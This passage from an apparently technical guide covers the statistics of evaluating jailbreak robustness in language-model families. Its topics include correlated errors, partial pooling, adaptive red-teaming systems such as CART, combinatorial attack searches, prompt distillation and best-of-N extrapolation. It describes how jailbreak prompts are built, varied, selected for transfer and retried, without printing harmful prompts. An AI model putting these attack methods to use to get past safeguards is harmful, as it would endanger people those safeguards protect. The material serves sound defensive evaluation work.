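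effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of models in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between any two models in the same cluster. The denominator is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. For a single cluster of *m* models whose results each have variance *σ*², the variance of their average is

(*σ*²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

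With *ρ* = 0 this is the usual *σ*²/*m*. With *ρ* = 1 it is *σ*², the same as for one model, because the other results only repeat the first.

If the 12 siblings have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5) = 12 / 6.5 ≈ 1.8, or fewer than two independent models. Adding more siblings barely helps, because the effective size of a single family can never exceed 1/*ρ*, or 2 here. Testing three models from each of four unrelated families, with the same correlation within each family, would give an effective sample size of six for the same amount of work.

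| Correlation within a family | 12 models from one family | 3 models from each of 4 families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

The right-hand column optimistically assumes that the families are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

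Some models known to be related often chose the same wrong answers. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is consistent with the vision model being based on a related language model. But the highest figure that Kim and colleagues single out, 99.9%, was for a Google model and a model from the company Writer, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An evaluator who treated those two models as independent would have counted nearly the same evidence twice.

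### Choosing a value for the correlation

Some of the clearest measurements of *ρ* come from panels of AI judges, whose answers researchers can check against trusted ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation between judges' errors of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven families, which made them worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 test items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

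The formula assumes that every pair in a cluster has about the same correlation. Kohli checked this by dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix (the table of correlations between every pair). That eigenvalue is 1 if the nine judges are all independent and 9 if they are all identical. It was 4.17, giving 9 / 4.17 ≈ 2.16, close to the formula's answer. An evaluator testing several kinds of sibling should make the same check, because three quantised copies may be almost identical while a merge resembles none of them.

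Whether two models belong to the same family is an imperfect guide to how closely their errors correlate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) predicted that judges built on the same model would make more similar errors than judges built on different ones. The correlation was 0.19 higher within families on one dataset but 0.08 lower on another. Three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56.

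Ignoring these correlations can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems showed a statistically significant difference when they treated every vote as independent, but not when they treated each test item as a single observation.

However, models that make similar mistakes when acting as judges may differ greatly in their resistance to jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold, from Grok 4.5 at the lowest to GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest. The evaluator should therefore treat 0.5 as an illustration and check whether the conclusion holds at 0.2 and 0.8.

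### Why the family estimate still holds

The earlier calculations about the family of 40 still hold even though siblings are correlated, because those calculations rely on the random draw and don't assume that the variants are independent.

Whether twelve sibling models are a good sample depends on the population the evaluator wants to describe. They are a poor sample of all chat models, because they represent only a small part of that population, but they can be a good sample of their own family. The more alike the family's members are, the more an evaluator can learn about the others from each result.

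### Estimating one sibling's failure rate from the others

Suppose the evaluator picks 12 siblings at random and runs each one 30 times. The failure counts are 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12, for a total of 54 failures in 360 runs, or 15%.

The evaluator could treat the siblings separately, which would give estimates from 0% to 40%, each based on only 30 runs. Or they could combine all the runs and assign every sibling a rate of 15%, which would ignore real differences between them. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each sibling's estimate towards the family average, and further when the sibling has fewer runs.

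A simple hierarchical model does this in two steps. It supposes that each sibling has its own true failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1) with mean *μ*. It then supposes that the sibling's failures follow the binomial formula with that rate. For a sibling with *k* failures in *n* runs, the estimate is

(*k* + *κμ*) / (*n* + *κ*),

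where *κ* describes how alike the siblings are. In effect, the rest of the family contributes *κ* extra runs of evidence about each sibling. A large *κ* means that the siblings have similar rates, so the family average counts for more.

The evaluator can estimate *κ* from the spread of the results. If every sibling had a true rate of 15%, the variance of the counts would be about 30 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 3.8. The observed variance is 13.5, so the true rates must differ. Under the model, the expected variance is

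*nμ*(1 − *μ*) × (*κ* + *n*) / (*κ* + 1),

which roughly matches the observed value when *κ* is 10.

| Failures in 30 runs | Sibling's own rate | Partly pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4% |
| 3 | 10% | 11% |
| 6 | 20% | 19% |
| 12 | 40% | 34% |

The siblings with no failures now have an estimated failure rate of about 4%, which is more believable than zero given how often related models failed. The estimate for the sibling with 12 failures falls from 40% to 34%, because the worst result is probably partly due to bad luck.

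The model's best estimate for an untested sibling is the family average of 15%, with a 95% range from about 1% to 41%. That estimate justifies warning the sibling's users but is far too uncertain to replace a test. Five clean runs would lower it only to 10%, while 300 would lower it to about 0.5%.

The design effect also reduces how precisely the 360 runs measure the family's average rate. Runs on the same sibling have a correlation of 1/(*κ* + 1), or about 0.09, so the 360 runs give about as much precision as 360 / (1 + 29 × 0.09) ≈ 100 independent runs. Spreading the same number of runs over more siblings would give a more precise average.

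Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator had no reason to expect one sibling to fail more often than another. If someone fine-tuned three of the siblings to stop refusing requests, those three need their own average, because pooling them with the rest would make them look safer than they are and the others look more dangerous.

The evaluator should also leave the flagship's original failure out of the average, because it was found by searching for failures. Fresh runs on the flagship avoid that problem, but the flagship is still not a random member of the family. With only 12 siblings, *μ* and *κ* are also uncertain, and a fuller analysis would account for this and give wider ranges.

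### When a sibling passes

It's tempting to conclude that a model is safe because a close sibling passed the same test. The model above can show how much a pass is worth if the evaluator applies it to whole models instead of runs. Suppose that each model in the family initially has a 20% chance of being vulnerable, and that the correlation between models is 0.5. After *f* models have failed and *s* have passed, the chance that the next one is vulnerable is

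(0.2 + *f*) / (1 + *f* + *s*).

| Results so far | Chance that the next model is vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One sibling passed | 10% |
| Flagship failed | 60% |
| Flagship failed, one sibling passed | 40% |
| Flagship failed, five siblings passed | 17% |
| Flagship failed, 11 siblings passed | 9% |

If the models were independent, the chance that the next sibling is vulnerable would stay at 20% regardless of earlier test results. With a correlation of 0.5, the flagship's failure raises that chance to 60%, and five siblings must then pass before it falls below 20%. After 11 passes, it is still nearly 10%.

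These figures assume that a test never misses a vulnerable model, but short tests often do. A sibling that fails 5% of the time has about a 21% chance of passing 30 independent runs.

A pass is also weak evidence if the evaluator only reran the prompts that broke the parent model. Tan and colleagues used the same standard method to write prompts against the parent and against each fine-tuned copy, then tested both sets on the copies. The prompts written against the copies succeeded between 29.6% and 70.2% of the time, roughly two to three times as often as the transferred ones in every model family. Many copies that resisted the parent's prompt would therefore have failed against one written for them.

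The inference is also unreliable when the untested model has had training that the tested one hasn't. A pass by Llama 2 13B would have been weak evidence about the newer 8B model, even though Meta made both. Likewise, a pass by one of the developer's own variants is weak evidence about a copy that someone else has fine-tuned on unknown data.

A pass on one model is most informative about another when the two differ only by a small, well-understood change, such as quantisation, and the test included new attacks as well as the original prompt. The evaluator could then reasonably run fewer tests on the second model. Skipping it altogether would be harder to justify if many people use it, since Tan and colleagues found that quantisation sometimes raised the success rate of jailbreaks by several points.

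## Which prompts should be tested once one is known to work?

The evaluator in the example has one prompt that jailbreaks the flagship. Running it again, on the flagship or other models in the family, shows only how they respond to that exact text, which an attacker can easily change. The evaluator therefore needs to test a set of variants of the prompt.

### Changing one part of the prompt at a time

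A jailbreak prompt combines a harmful request with a mechanism, the technique that gets the request past the safeguards. It also has a wording, a language and a format, and it may assign the model a role or extend over several turns of conversation. Changing one part at a time is clearer, because if the evaluator changes them all together and the jailbreak stops working, nobody can tell which change mattered.

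| Keep | Change | What it suggests if the model still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and request | Wording | Blocking the exact prompt won't fix the flaw |
| Mechanism and request | Language, format, role or number of turns | The flaw doesn't depend on one setting |
| Mechanism | Request | The jailbreak may be universal |
| Request | Mechanism | The safeguards are weak on that subject |

If the tester's mechanism works on 18 of 20 chemistry requests but only 1 of 20 requests about cyberattacks, the developer should look first at the safeguards for chemistry. If instead many different mechanisms work on the original request and few work on any other, the gap is probably specific to that request.

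Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, tried nine published jailbreak techniques on the same 100 harmful requests. On Google's Gemma 4, the estimated rate of harmful responses was 3.5% for the plain requests and 62.8% with the most effective technique. Two techniques elicited harmful responses less often than the plain requests did, so an evaluator who had tried only those two would have thought the model robust.

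The ranking of techniques also changed between models. When Zhou and Wang ranked nine techniques by their average position across requests, one role-playing technique came third on Gemma 3 and last on Gemma 4. A technique that has no effect on the flagship model may therefore still be worth trying on another model in the family.

Changing one part at a time can miss flaws that appear only when two changes are combined, such as a role-play that works only in Welsh. Six on-or-off changes allow 64 combinations, but a covering array can include every pair of settings in only six prompts. Covering arrays suit prompts better than models, because the evaluator can write any combination that makes sense but has to wait for someone to publish a model.

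The evaluator also has to check that each new prompt still contains the same request. If a translation softens the request, the model may give a harmless answer because of the softer wording rather than the change of language.

### Using each result to choose the next test

Even a modest list of changes produces more prompts than the evaluator can run. One solution is to use the results so far to choose what to test next. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that does this. The name stands for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, where red teaming means testing a system by attacking it.

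CART uses three models. A Challenger writes a test, the Target responds, and a Judge decides whether the response is a failure and how serious it is. By default, CART has 12 risk categories, including jailbreaks, hallucination, excessive refusal and "permission creep", in which an AI agent takes more authority than its task needs. CART also labels each test with one of nine capabilities, such as reasoning or consistency across languages, and builds it with one of 12 strategies.

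Variant testing and boundary testing are particularly useful after a failure. Variant testing repeats the same mechanism with a different wording, language, role, scenario or format. Boundary testing tries requests close to the line between what the model should answer and what it should refuse. It can reveal refusals of harmless requests as well as answers to harmful ones.

CART begins each run by testing every risk category once. After that, about one test in four starts from a case in a stored collection, such as a public benchmark. For the rest, CART chooses a category by Thompson sampling and a strategy largely at random. It gives the Challenger short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five highest-scoring ones. The Challenger must make each new test differ from recent ones in at least three ways, because it might otherwise keep rewriting one successful prompt.

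Thompson sampling is a method for dividing effort between options that have paid off and options that nobody has tried much. For a category *r* with *f* failures in *n* tests, CART draws a random number

*θ*ᵣ from Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1),

and tests the category with the highest draw. The beta distribution here describes what the results so far suggest about the category's failure rate. It is narrow for a category with many tests and covers everything from 0 to 1 for a category with none.

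Suppose that the evaluator has three categories to choose from:

| Category | Failures so far | Mean of the distribution | Chance of being tested next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 6 of 10 | 58% | 58% |
| Hallucination | 1 of 10 | 17% | Under 1% |
| Permission creep | Untested | 50% | 42% |

A rule that always returned to the category with the most failures would never reach permission creep. Thompson sampling gives it a 42% chance of being tested next because its failure rate could be anything. After five tests in that category, the chance falls to about 2% if the model passes them all and rises to about 74% if it fails four.

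Zhang, Lv and colleagues describe a 99-round run in which the first 12 tests found no failures. The thirteenth found one, in a category for falsehoods that grow as the model reasons from them. Of the 87 tests after the first 12, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues report that, in their main experiments, CART found a higher failure rate than the unchanged stored prompts for every target on which they ran both. The gap was widest for AI agents that use tools, where the unchanged prompts found almost no failures. But on tests of instruction-following built from standard harm benchmarks, Kimi K2.6's average risk score was lower with CART (0.17 out of 5) than with the unchanged prompts (0.52). An evaluator who has a fixed list of prompts should therefore run it as well as adaptive tests such as CART's.

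The failure rates from CART depend heavily on which model writes the tests. In another experiment, Zhang, Lv and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the Target and tried every pairing of seven models as Challenger and Judge. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, compared with 0% to 5.5% for the unchanged prompts. Across the seven Judges, the rate averaged 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as Challenger and 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of Challenger accounted for 74% of the variation and the choice of Judge for about 6%, with the rest due to particular pairings or chance.

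Longer runs don't solve this problem. With GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, the average failure rate barely changed between 225 and 285 tests, but that stability doesn't show the rate was right, because it settled at 27.7% with one Judge and 77.0% with another for the same Target. Zhang, Lv and colleagues say that such rates describe what the search found, not how often failures occur in use. They ran each pairing only once and report no confidence intervals.

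CART's method is a good way for the evaluator in the example to find other faults in the flagship. The evaluator can record the tester's jailbreak as one failure in one test. The method would then be likely to choose the jailbreak's category early, but it could still choose the others.

### Combining techniques at random

FAR.AI instead fixes the list of attacks for its leaderboard before testing starts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) starts with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. The rest modify an attack, for example by adding a persona, encoding the text or sending a follow-up message. There are more than 100 million valid combinations.

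The random pool contained 1,000 attacks, spread evenly over the 23 core techniques, with the other parts drawn at random. For the expert pool, one experienced tester specified 500 attacks, also spread evenly over the 23 techniques but with additions that tend to work in practice. Each attack was tested on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

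Running all 1,500 attacks on four models with all 360 requests would have taken 2.16 million tests. They used three stages instead:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The first stage took 240,000 tests, and an attack continued in a domain only if it had passed the first stage in that domain. An attack that passed the third stage counted as universal for the model and domain it was tested on.

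Small early stages work well here because their threshold is much lower than the final one. If results on different requests are independent, an attack with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing the first stage. An attack with a true rate of 25% has an 11% chance of passing the first stage and less than a 0.1% chance of passing both the first and second.

The searches found universal jailbreaks only on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Per attack, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random search on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The jailbreaks found by random search tended to work in only one domain, while many more of the expert's worked in three or more.

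The random and expert searches found the models weak in much the same places. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the rank correlation between the random and expert success rates was 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of the same weak points and did not uncover different ones. A low-effort random sweep may therefore help an evaluator without an expert decide where to look harder. But the expert built attacks from the same 67 techniques, so the experiment had little chance of finding a different kind of weakness.

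The random pool also shows which techniques are effective. Because each technique was included independently of the others, Timm and colleagues could compare the success rates of attacks with and without it. Some techniques raised the success rate across models and domains, while others helped only in some. The same comparison would be misleading for the expert's attacks, because a weak technique that the expert always paired with strong ones would look effective.

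The count of universal jailbreaks is more likely to be too low than too high. On a human-labelled sample, the automated judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless responses but missed 23.6% of harmful ones, including a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the harmful responses to every biology attack, even an attack that always worked would score about 67% and not count as universal. The miss rate can't be that high for every attack, since ten of the expert's attacks passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of a universal biology jailbreak from either search on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it looks.

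Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because running them at this scale would cost too much. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks produced almost all of its confirmed jailbreaks. The most effective kind succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5 and 8.8% of requests to Fable 5.1. These rates are for individual requests, so they are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks on Fable 5. They show that a model can pass a large fixed set of prompts and still fail when the attacker responds to its refusals.

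### Choosing prompts on some models for use on others

The evaluator also needs prompts for the flagship's siblings, and designing new attacks for each one would be slow. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tested a faster method, JBDistill, in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They used existing attack methods to generate a large pool of prompts against four small development models, then ranked the prompts by how many of the four each one jailbroke. They kept the top 500 and ran them on models not used in the selection.

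Averaged over ten of these held-out models, the chosen prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. For multi-turn attacks, the figures were 77.5% and 46.0%. Prompts that had succeeded on several small models were therefore more likely than random ones to succeed on other models, including larger and newer ones.

The prompts did not seem to need a development model from the same family as the target. When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues removed both Llama models from the four development models and rebuilt the prompt set, its success rate on a larger Llama model fell from 93.8% to 93.6%. This makes the method promising for the comparison models from other developers.

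The method can fail on a model with unusual defences. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues state that the prompts succeeded more than 60% of the time on every one of 13 held-out models, but their own analysis gives a success rate of 7.0% for one held-out variant, Llama3-8B-RR. The average across models does not show such an exception, and an evaluator who saw only the 7.0% might wrongly conclude that the variant also resists other attacks.

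Choosing the strongest prompts also reduces the range of requests covered. The pool came from 200 harmful requests, and the top 500 prompts covered only 77.5% of them. To correct this, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues took the best prompt for each request, then filled the remaining places with the strongest prompts overall. The resulting set covered all 200 requests and still succeeded 80.3% of the time.

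In the example, the developer's 4 variants could serve as the development models. The evaluator would rank candidate prompts by how many of the 4 they break, select at least one for each request, and run the selected prompts on the other 36. This is a good way to find vulnerable variants with few runs, but not a good way to estimate a failure rate.

### Testing the neighbours of each failure

Evaluators who follow up failures usually overestimate the failure rate, because they run more tests where the model is weak. Adaptive cluster sampling, which the statistician Steven Thompson introduced in 1990 for rare, clustered populations, corrects for this with weights. It is unrelated to Thompson sampling, which William Thompson introduced in 1933.

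The evaluator starts by testing a random sample from a list of prompts. Whenever a prompt makes the model fail, the evaluator tests that prompt's neighbours on the list, and repeats this for each new failure until all the remaining neighbours pass. The failing prompts connected in this way form a cluster.

Large clusters are more likely to enter the sample, because drawing any one of their members leads the evaluator to all the others. If the list has *N* prompts, the first sample has *n* and a cluster has *m*, the chance that the cluster enters is

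1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

The evaluator divides the number of prompts in each cluster by this chance, adds up the results and divides by *N*.

Suppose that a list has 1,000 prompts and the evaluator draws 50. Three of them produce failures, and following the neighbours takes another 40 tests and reveals 15 more failing prompts. The 18 failing prompts form three clusters:

| Failing prompts in the cluster | Chance of entering the sample | Failing prompts it represents |
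|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 26 |
| 5 | 23% | 22 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

The estimated total is 68 failing prompts, or 6.8% of the list. Dividing the 18 failures by the 90 tests would have given 20%. The neighbours that passed were tested only because a prompt next to them failed, so they count as zero and need no weight.

The original 50 prompts alone give a valid estimate of 6%, so the main benefit of the extra tests is 15 more failures to study. The weighted estimate can also be more precise when failures are rare and tightly clustered, although an estimate based on three clusters is still rough.

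The evaluator has to decide what "neighbour" means before testing begins. Neighbours might be the same request in two languages, two requests in the same narrow category that use the same mechanism, or two prompts whose meanings are close by some numerical measure. For attacks like FAR.AI's, they could be combinations that differ in one technique. With a broad definition, the evaluator finds more failures but may have to test much of the list.

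If one prompt is a neighbour of another, the second must also be a neighbour of the first, and both must be on the original list. If a model writes new variations after each failure, as CART's Challenger does, nobody knows what chance those prompts had of entering the sample, and the weights no longer apply. Stopping partway through a cluster causes a similar problem, because the evaluator doesn't know how large the cluster is. With a tight budget, it is safer to estimate the rate from the first random sample and report the neighbours separately.

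Counting neighbouring prompts separately also overstates how many different flaws the evaluator has found. Timm and colleagues adjust for this when they estimate the cost of a jailbreak. Excluding techniques common to every attack, they measure the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques both use divided by the number either uses. If two attacks each use four techniques and share three, their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

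They then use the overlaps as correlations in a formula for the effective sample size. When all the jailbreaks count equally, this formula reduces to the one used earlier for sibling models. Ten jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.6 between every pair count as about 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6 distinct ones. Reporting "ten jailbreaks" would therefore overstate how varied the problem is, even if all ten work.

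### Why the worst prompts look worse than they are

The prompts that failed most often in a search will usually have true failure rates lower than the search found. Suppose 100 prompts each have a true failure rate of 20%, and an evaluator runs each one ten times. There is a 96% chance that at least one fails five times or more. The evaluator might report a 50% failure rate for that prompt, but in ten new runs it would fail twice on average.

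This is selection bias. The worst results in a search partly reflect real weakness and partly bad luck, and only the weakness persists on retesting. The bias grows with the number of prompts the evaluator compares and shrinks with the number of runs on each. Partial pooling, which pulled the worst sibling's estimate towards the family average, can correct some of the bias. Fresh data is better because it requires fewer assumptions.

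Zhou and Wang use one set of data to choose attacks and another to measure them. For each prompt, they take the 100 tokens (words or parts of words) most likely to begin the model's response and collect 100 responses starting with each. The shares of harmful responses for these first tokens form what they call a risk landscape. A prompt can look safe because the most likely first token leads to a refusal, even though other first tokens often lead to harmful responses.

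They then compare the nine techniques on each request and pick the strongest. For each opening, they randomly assign 16 responses to choosing the technique, 16 to setting up an experimental defence, and the rest to measuring the result. The responses used to choose a technique therefore never count towards its measured rate. They repeat the division 20 times so that the result doesn't depend on one random split.

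Zhou and Wang did the same with a new attack of their own. They screened 11 candidate prompts for each request, selected the best one and collected 10,000 new responses to it. Measured this way, the new attack produced harmful responses 79.5% of the time on Gemma 4, compared with 62.8% for the best of the nine existing techniques. They call the screening scores "selection-biased" and don't use them as evidence that the attack works. They don't report how large the bias was.

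Their experiments also give a reason to keep some of the weaker prompts. On Gemma 3, choosing the technique with the highest failure rate for each request gave an average failure rate of 97.1%, which fell to 56.5% once the defence was in place. Choosing techniques for their expected strength against the defence gave a lower initial rate of 91.3%, which fell only to 86.7%. An evaluator who keeps only the prompts that work best now may miss those that would still work after a fix.

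Zhou and Wang divided responses to the same 100 requests, so the fresh data controls for chance in the individual responses but not in the choice of requests. A technique might suit those 100 requests unusually well and do worse on others. To find out, the evaluator needs prompts with requests that the search never used.

FAR.AI's design is a partial example. The second stage uses different requests from the first, but the third uses all 72 in each domain, including the 32 from the earlier stages. Reusing those 32 probably makes little difference to the count of universal jailbreaks, because an attack strong enough to pass at 75% would nearly always have passed the earlier stages. Using only the 40 new requests would give a more accurate success rate.

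The evaluator in the example can divide the list before searching. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues has 24 prompts in each of 11 categories. Randomly assigning 12 from each category to the search and 12 to measurement gives two sets of 132. Rewordings and translations of the same request should go into the same set, because otherwise the search will use measurement prompts in another form. The evaluator should also ask which requests the tester used to develop the jailbreak and keep those out of the measurement set.

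Once the search is over, the evaluator stops changing the mechanism and applies it to the 132 held-out requests. If 40 of them produce failures, the estimated failure rate for requests like those on the list is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 38%. If the evaluator then studies the failures and improves the mechanism, those 132 requests have become part of the search, and the evaluator needs a new held-out set to measure the new version.

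## How many times should each prompt be run?

In the last example, the evaluator ran 132 held-out requests once each and saw 40 failures. Some of the other 92 would probably fail on a second or third run. Repeating prompts would reveal those failures but leave fewer runs for new prompts.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zhou and Wang found that a different first token can lead to a harmful answer instead of a refusal.

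The temperature setting controls how randomly each token is chosen. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. Outputs can still vary at 0 because rounding differences in the host's calculations can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The evaluator should therefore test at the temperature users get.

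According to the same study, a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three runs per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. Three or ten runs are enough to label most prompts correctly but will usually miss rare failures. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing at least once in three runs and about a 10% chance in ten.

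*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) also recommends about three runs. Luo and Gowda tested four small models on prompts from a public jailbreak benchmark, took one to five responses per prompt, and counted a jailbreak as successful if any response was harmful. The success rate rose with each extra response, but most of the rise came early. With three responses per prompt, they found 16 successful outputs from distilgpt2, a model with little safety training, and 4 from Gemma, or about 2% of cases.

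Their data can't show that three runs catch most failures. They stopped at five runs per prompt, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs would almost never have appeared, and four successes are too few to show where Gemma's curve flattens. They also labelled responses using simple rules, such as checking for a refusal.

### The chance of at least one failure

If a prompt fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance that it passes all *k* runs is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

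1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a prompt triggers the failure in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This formula assumes the runs are independent. If the host stores its responses and returns the same one each time, 100 runs provide no more information than one.

Putting the average failure rate of a whole set of prompts into this formula usually gives a result that is too high. Suppose half the prompts fail 2% of the time and the other half never fail. The average is still 1%, but the share of prompts that fail at least once in 100 runs is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100), or about 43%.

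| Prompts with an average failure rate of 1% | Broken within 100 runs | Broken within 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All fail 1% of the time | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| Half fail 2% of the time, half never | 43% | 50% |
| One in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

One run per prompt would give about 1% in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them. The difference matters if attackers can retry, because in the first case they eventually get an answer to every prompt, while in the last case retrying doesn't help.

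Repeated runs also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, the earlier judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers would flag at least one answer in 100 runs for 87% of the prompts that never fail. Those errors would raise the average failure rate by only about two percentage points.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much repetition can reveal. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. For each request, they first generated one response by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1.

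| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in the single response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Three of these models differ little after one response but widely after 10,000. With so many samples, even rare judging errors could distort the figures. A judge that wrongly flagged, on average, one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of safe requests as broken. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

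### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Few evaluators can run each prompt 10,000 times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER that predicts the chance of at least one success in many attempts from the results of a few. Each attempt in the paper's experiments generates a new attack prompt for the same harmful request, so the rates describe requests, but the same mathematics applies to repeated runs of a fixed prompt.

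SABER treats each request as having its own success rate *θ*, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. This is the same approach as partial pooling across sibling models, with requests in place of models. The evaluator makes *n* attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the values of *α* and *β* that make those counts most likely.

A request with rate *θ* survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − *θ*)^*N*. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of requests that remain unbroken:

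[Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × [Γ(*β* + *N*) / Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large *N*, this is close to a constant multiplied by *N*^(−*α*). The unbroken share therefore shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts, and it shrinks faster when *α* is larger.

The version that worked best starts from the share of requests broken within *n* attempts, *S*ₙ, and uses only *α* to extrapolate:

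share broken within *N* attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*ₙ) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

If 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the predicted share that break within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts on each request to measure the true success rates, but gave SABER the results of only 100. Its predictions of the success rate at 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed rate into the formula for the chance of at least one success, was off by 12.04 points. It tends to predict too few successes because it gives any request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding.

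SABER also underestimated the true figure in 9 of the 12 combinations. The largest underestimate was about six points, with a prediction of 82.5% against a true figure of 88.6%. An evaluator should therefore assume that the model is slightly less safe than SABER predicts.

Two attacks can swap rank as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, with a much cruder method that randomly changes letters in a request. ADV-LLM was more successful on a single attempt, but the cruder method had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. Within 1,000 attempts, the cruder method succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

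The fitted distributions help to explain the reversal. Their average success rates per attempt are about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the random changes. But ADV-LLM's successes were concentrated on some of the requests, which gave it an *α* of only 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the random changes. At those values, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves 69% of the unbroken requests unbroken for ADV-LLM and 43% for the random changes. If attackers can retry easily, an evaluator who ran each attack once per request would have wrongly reported ADV-LLM as the greater threat.

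The beta distribution is an assumption, though it passed tests of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. Its main weakness is that it implies every request will eventually break. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fixed share of requests never break, so the curve levels off below 100%. An evaluator can't estimate that share from a few runs, because a request that never breaks looks the same as one that breaks once in 100,000 attempts.

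Extrapolation can also go wrong in the other direction. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) show in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that the shape of the curve depends on the safest prompts. If some prompts have failure rates arbitrarily close to zero, the share of prompts still unbroken shrinks as a power of the number of runs, as in SABER. If every prompt fails at or above some minimum rate, the share shrinks exponentially. With a minimum of 1%, for example, fewer than one prompt in 20,000 would remain unbroken after 1,000 runs.

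Halder and colleagues found that attacks on a small Llama model succeeded faster than a power law predicts, while those on a stronger GPT model stayed close to one. An evaluator who fits a power law to a weak variant may therefore underestimate how quickly it breaks. Predicting results for ten times as many attempts as the evaluator made has some experimental support, but predicting them for a thousand times as many is mostly guesswork.

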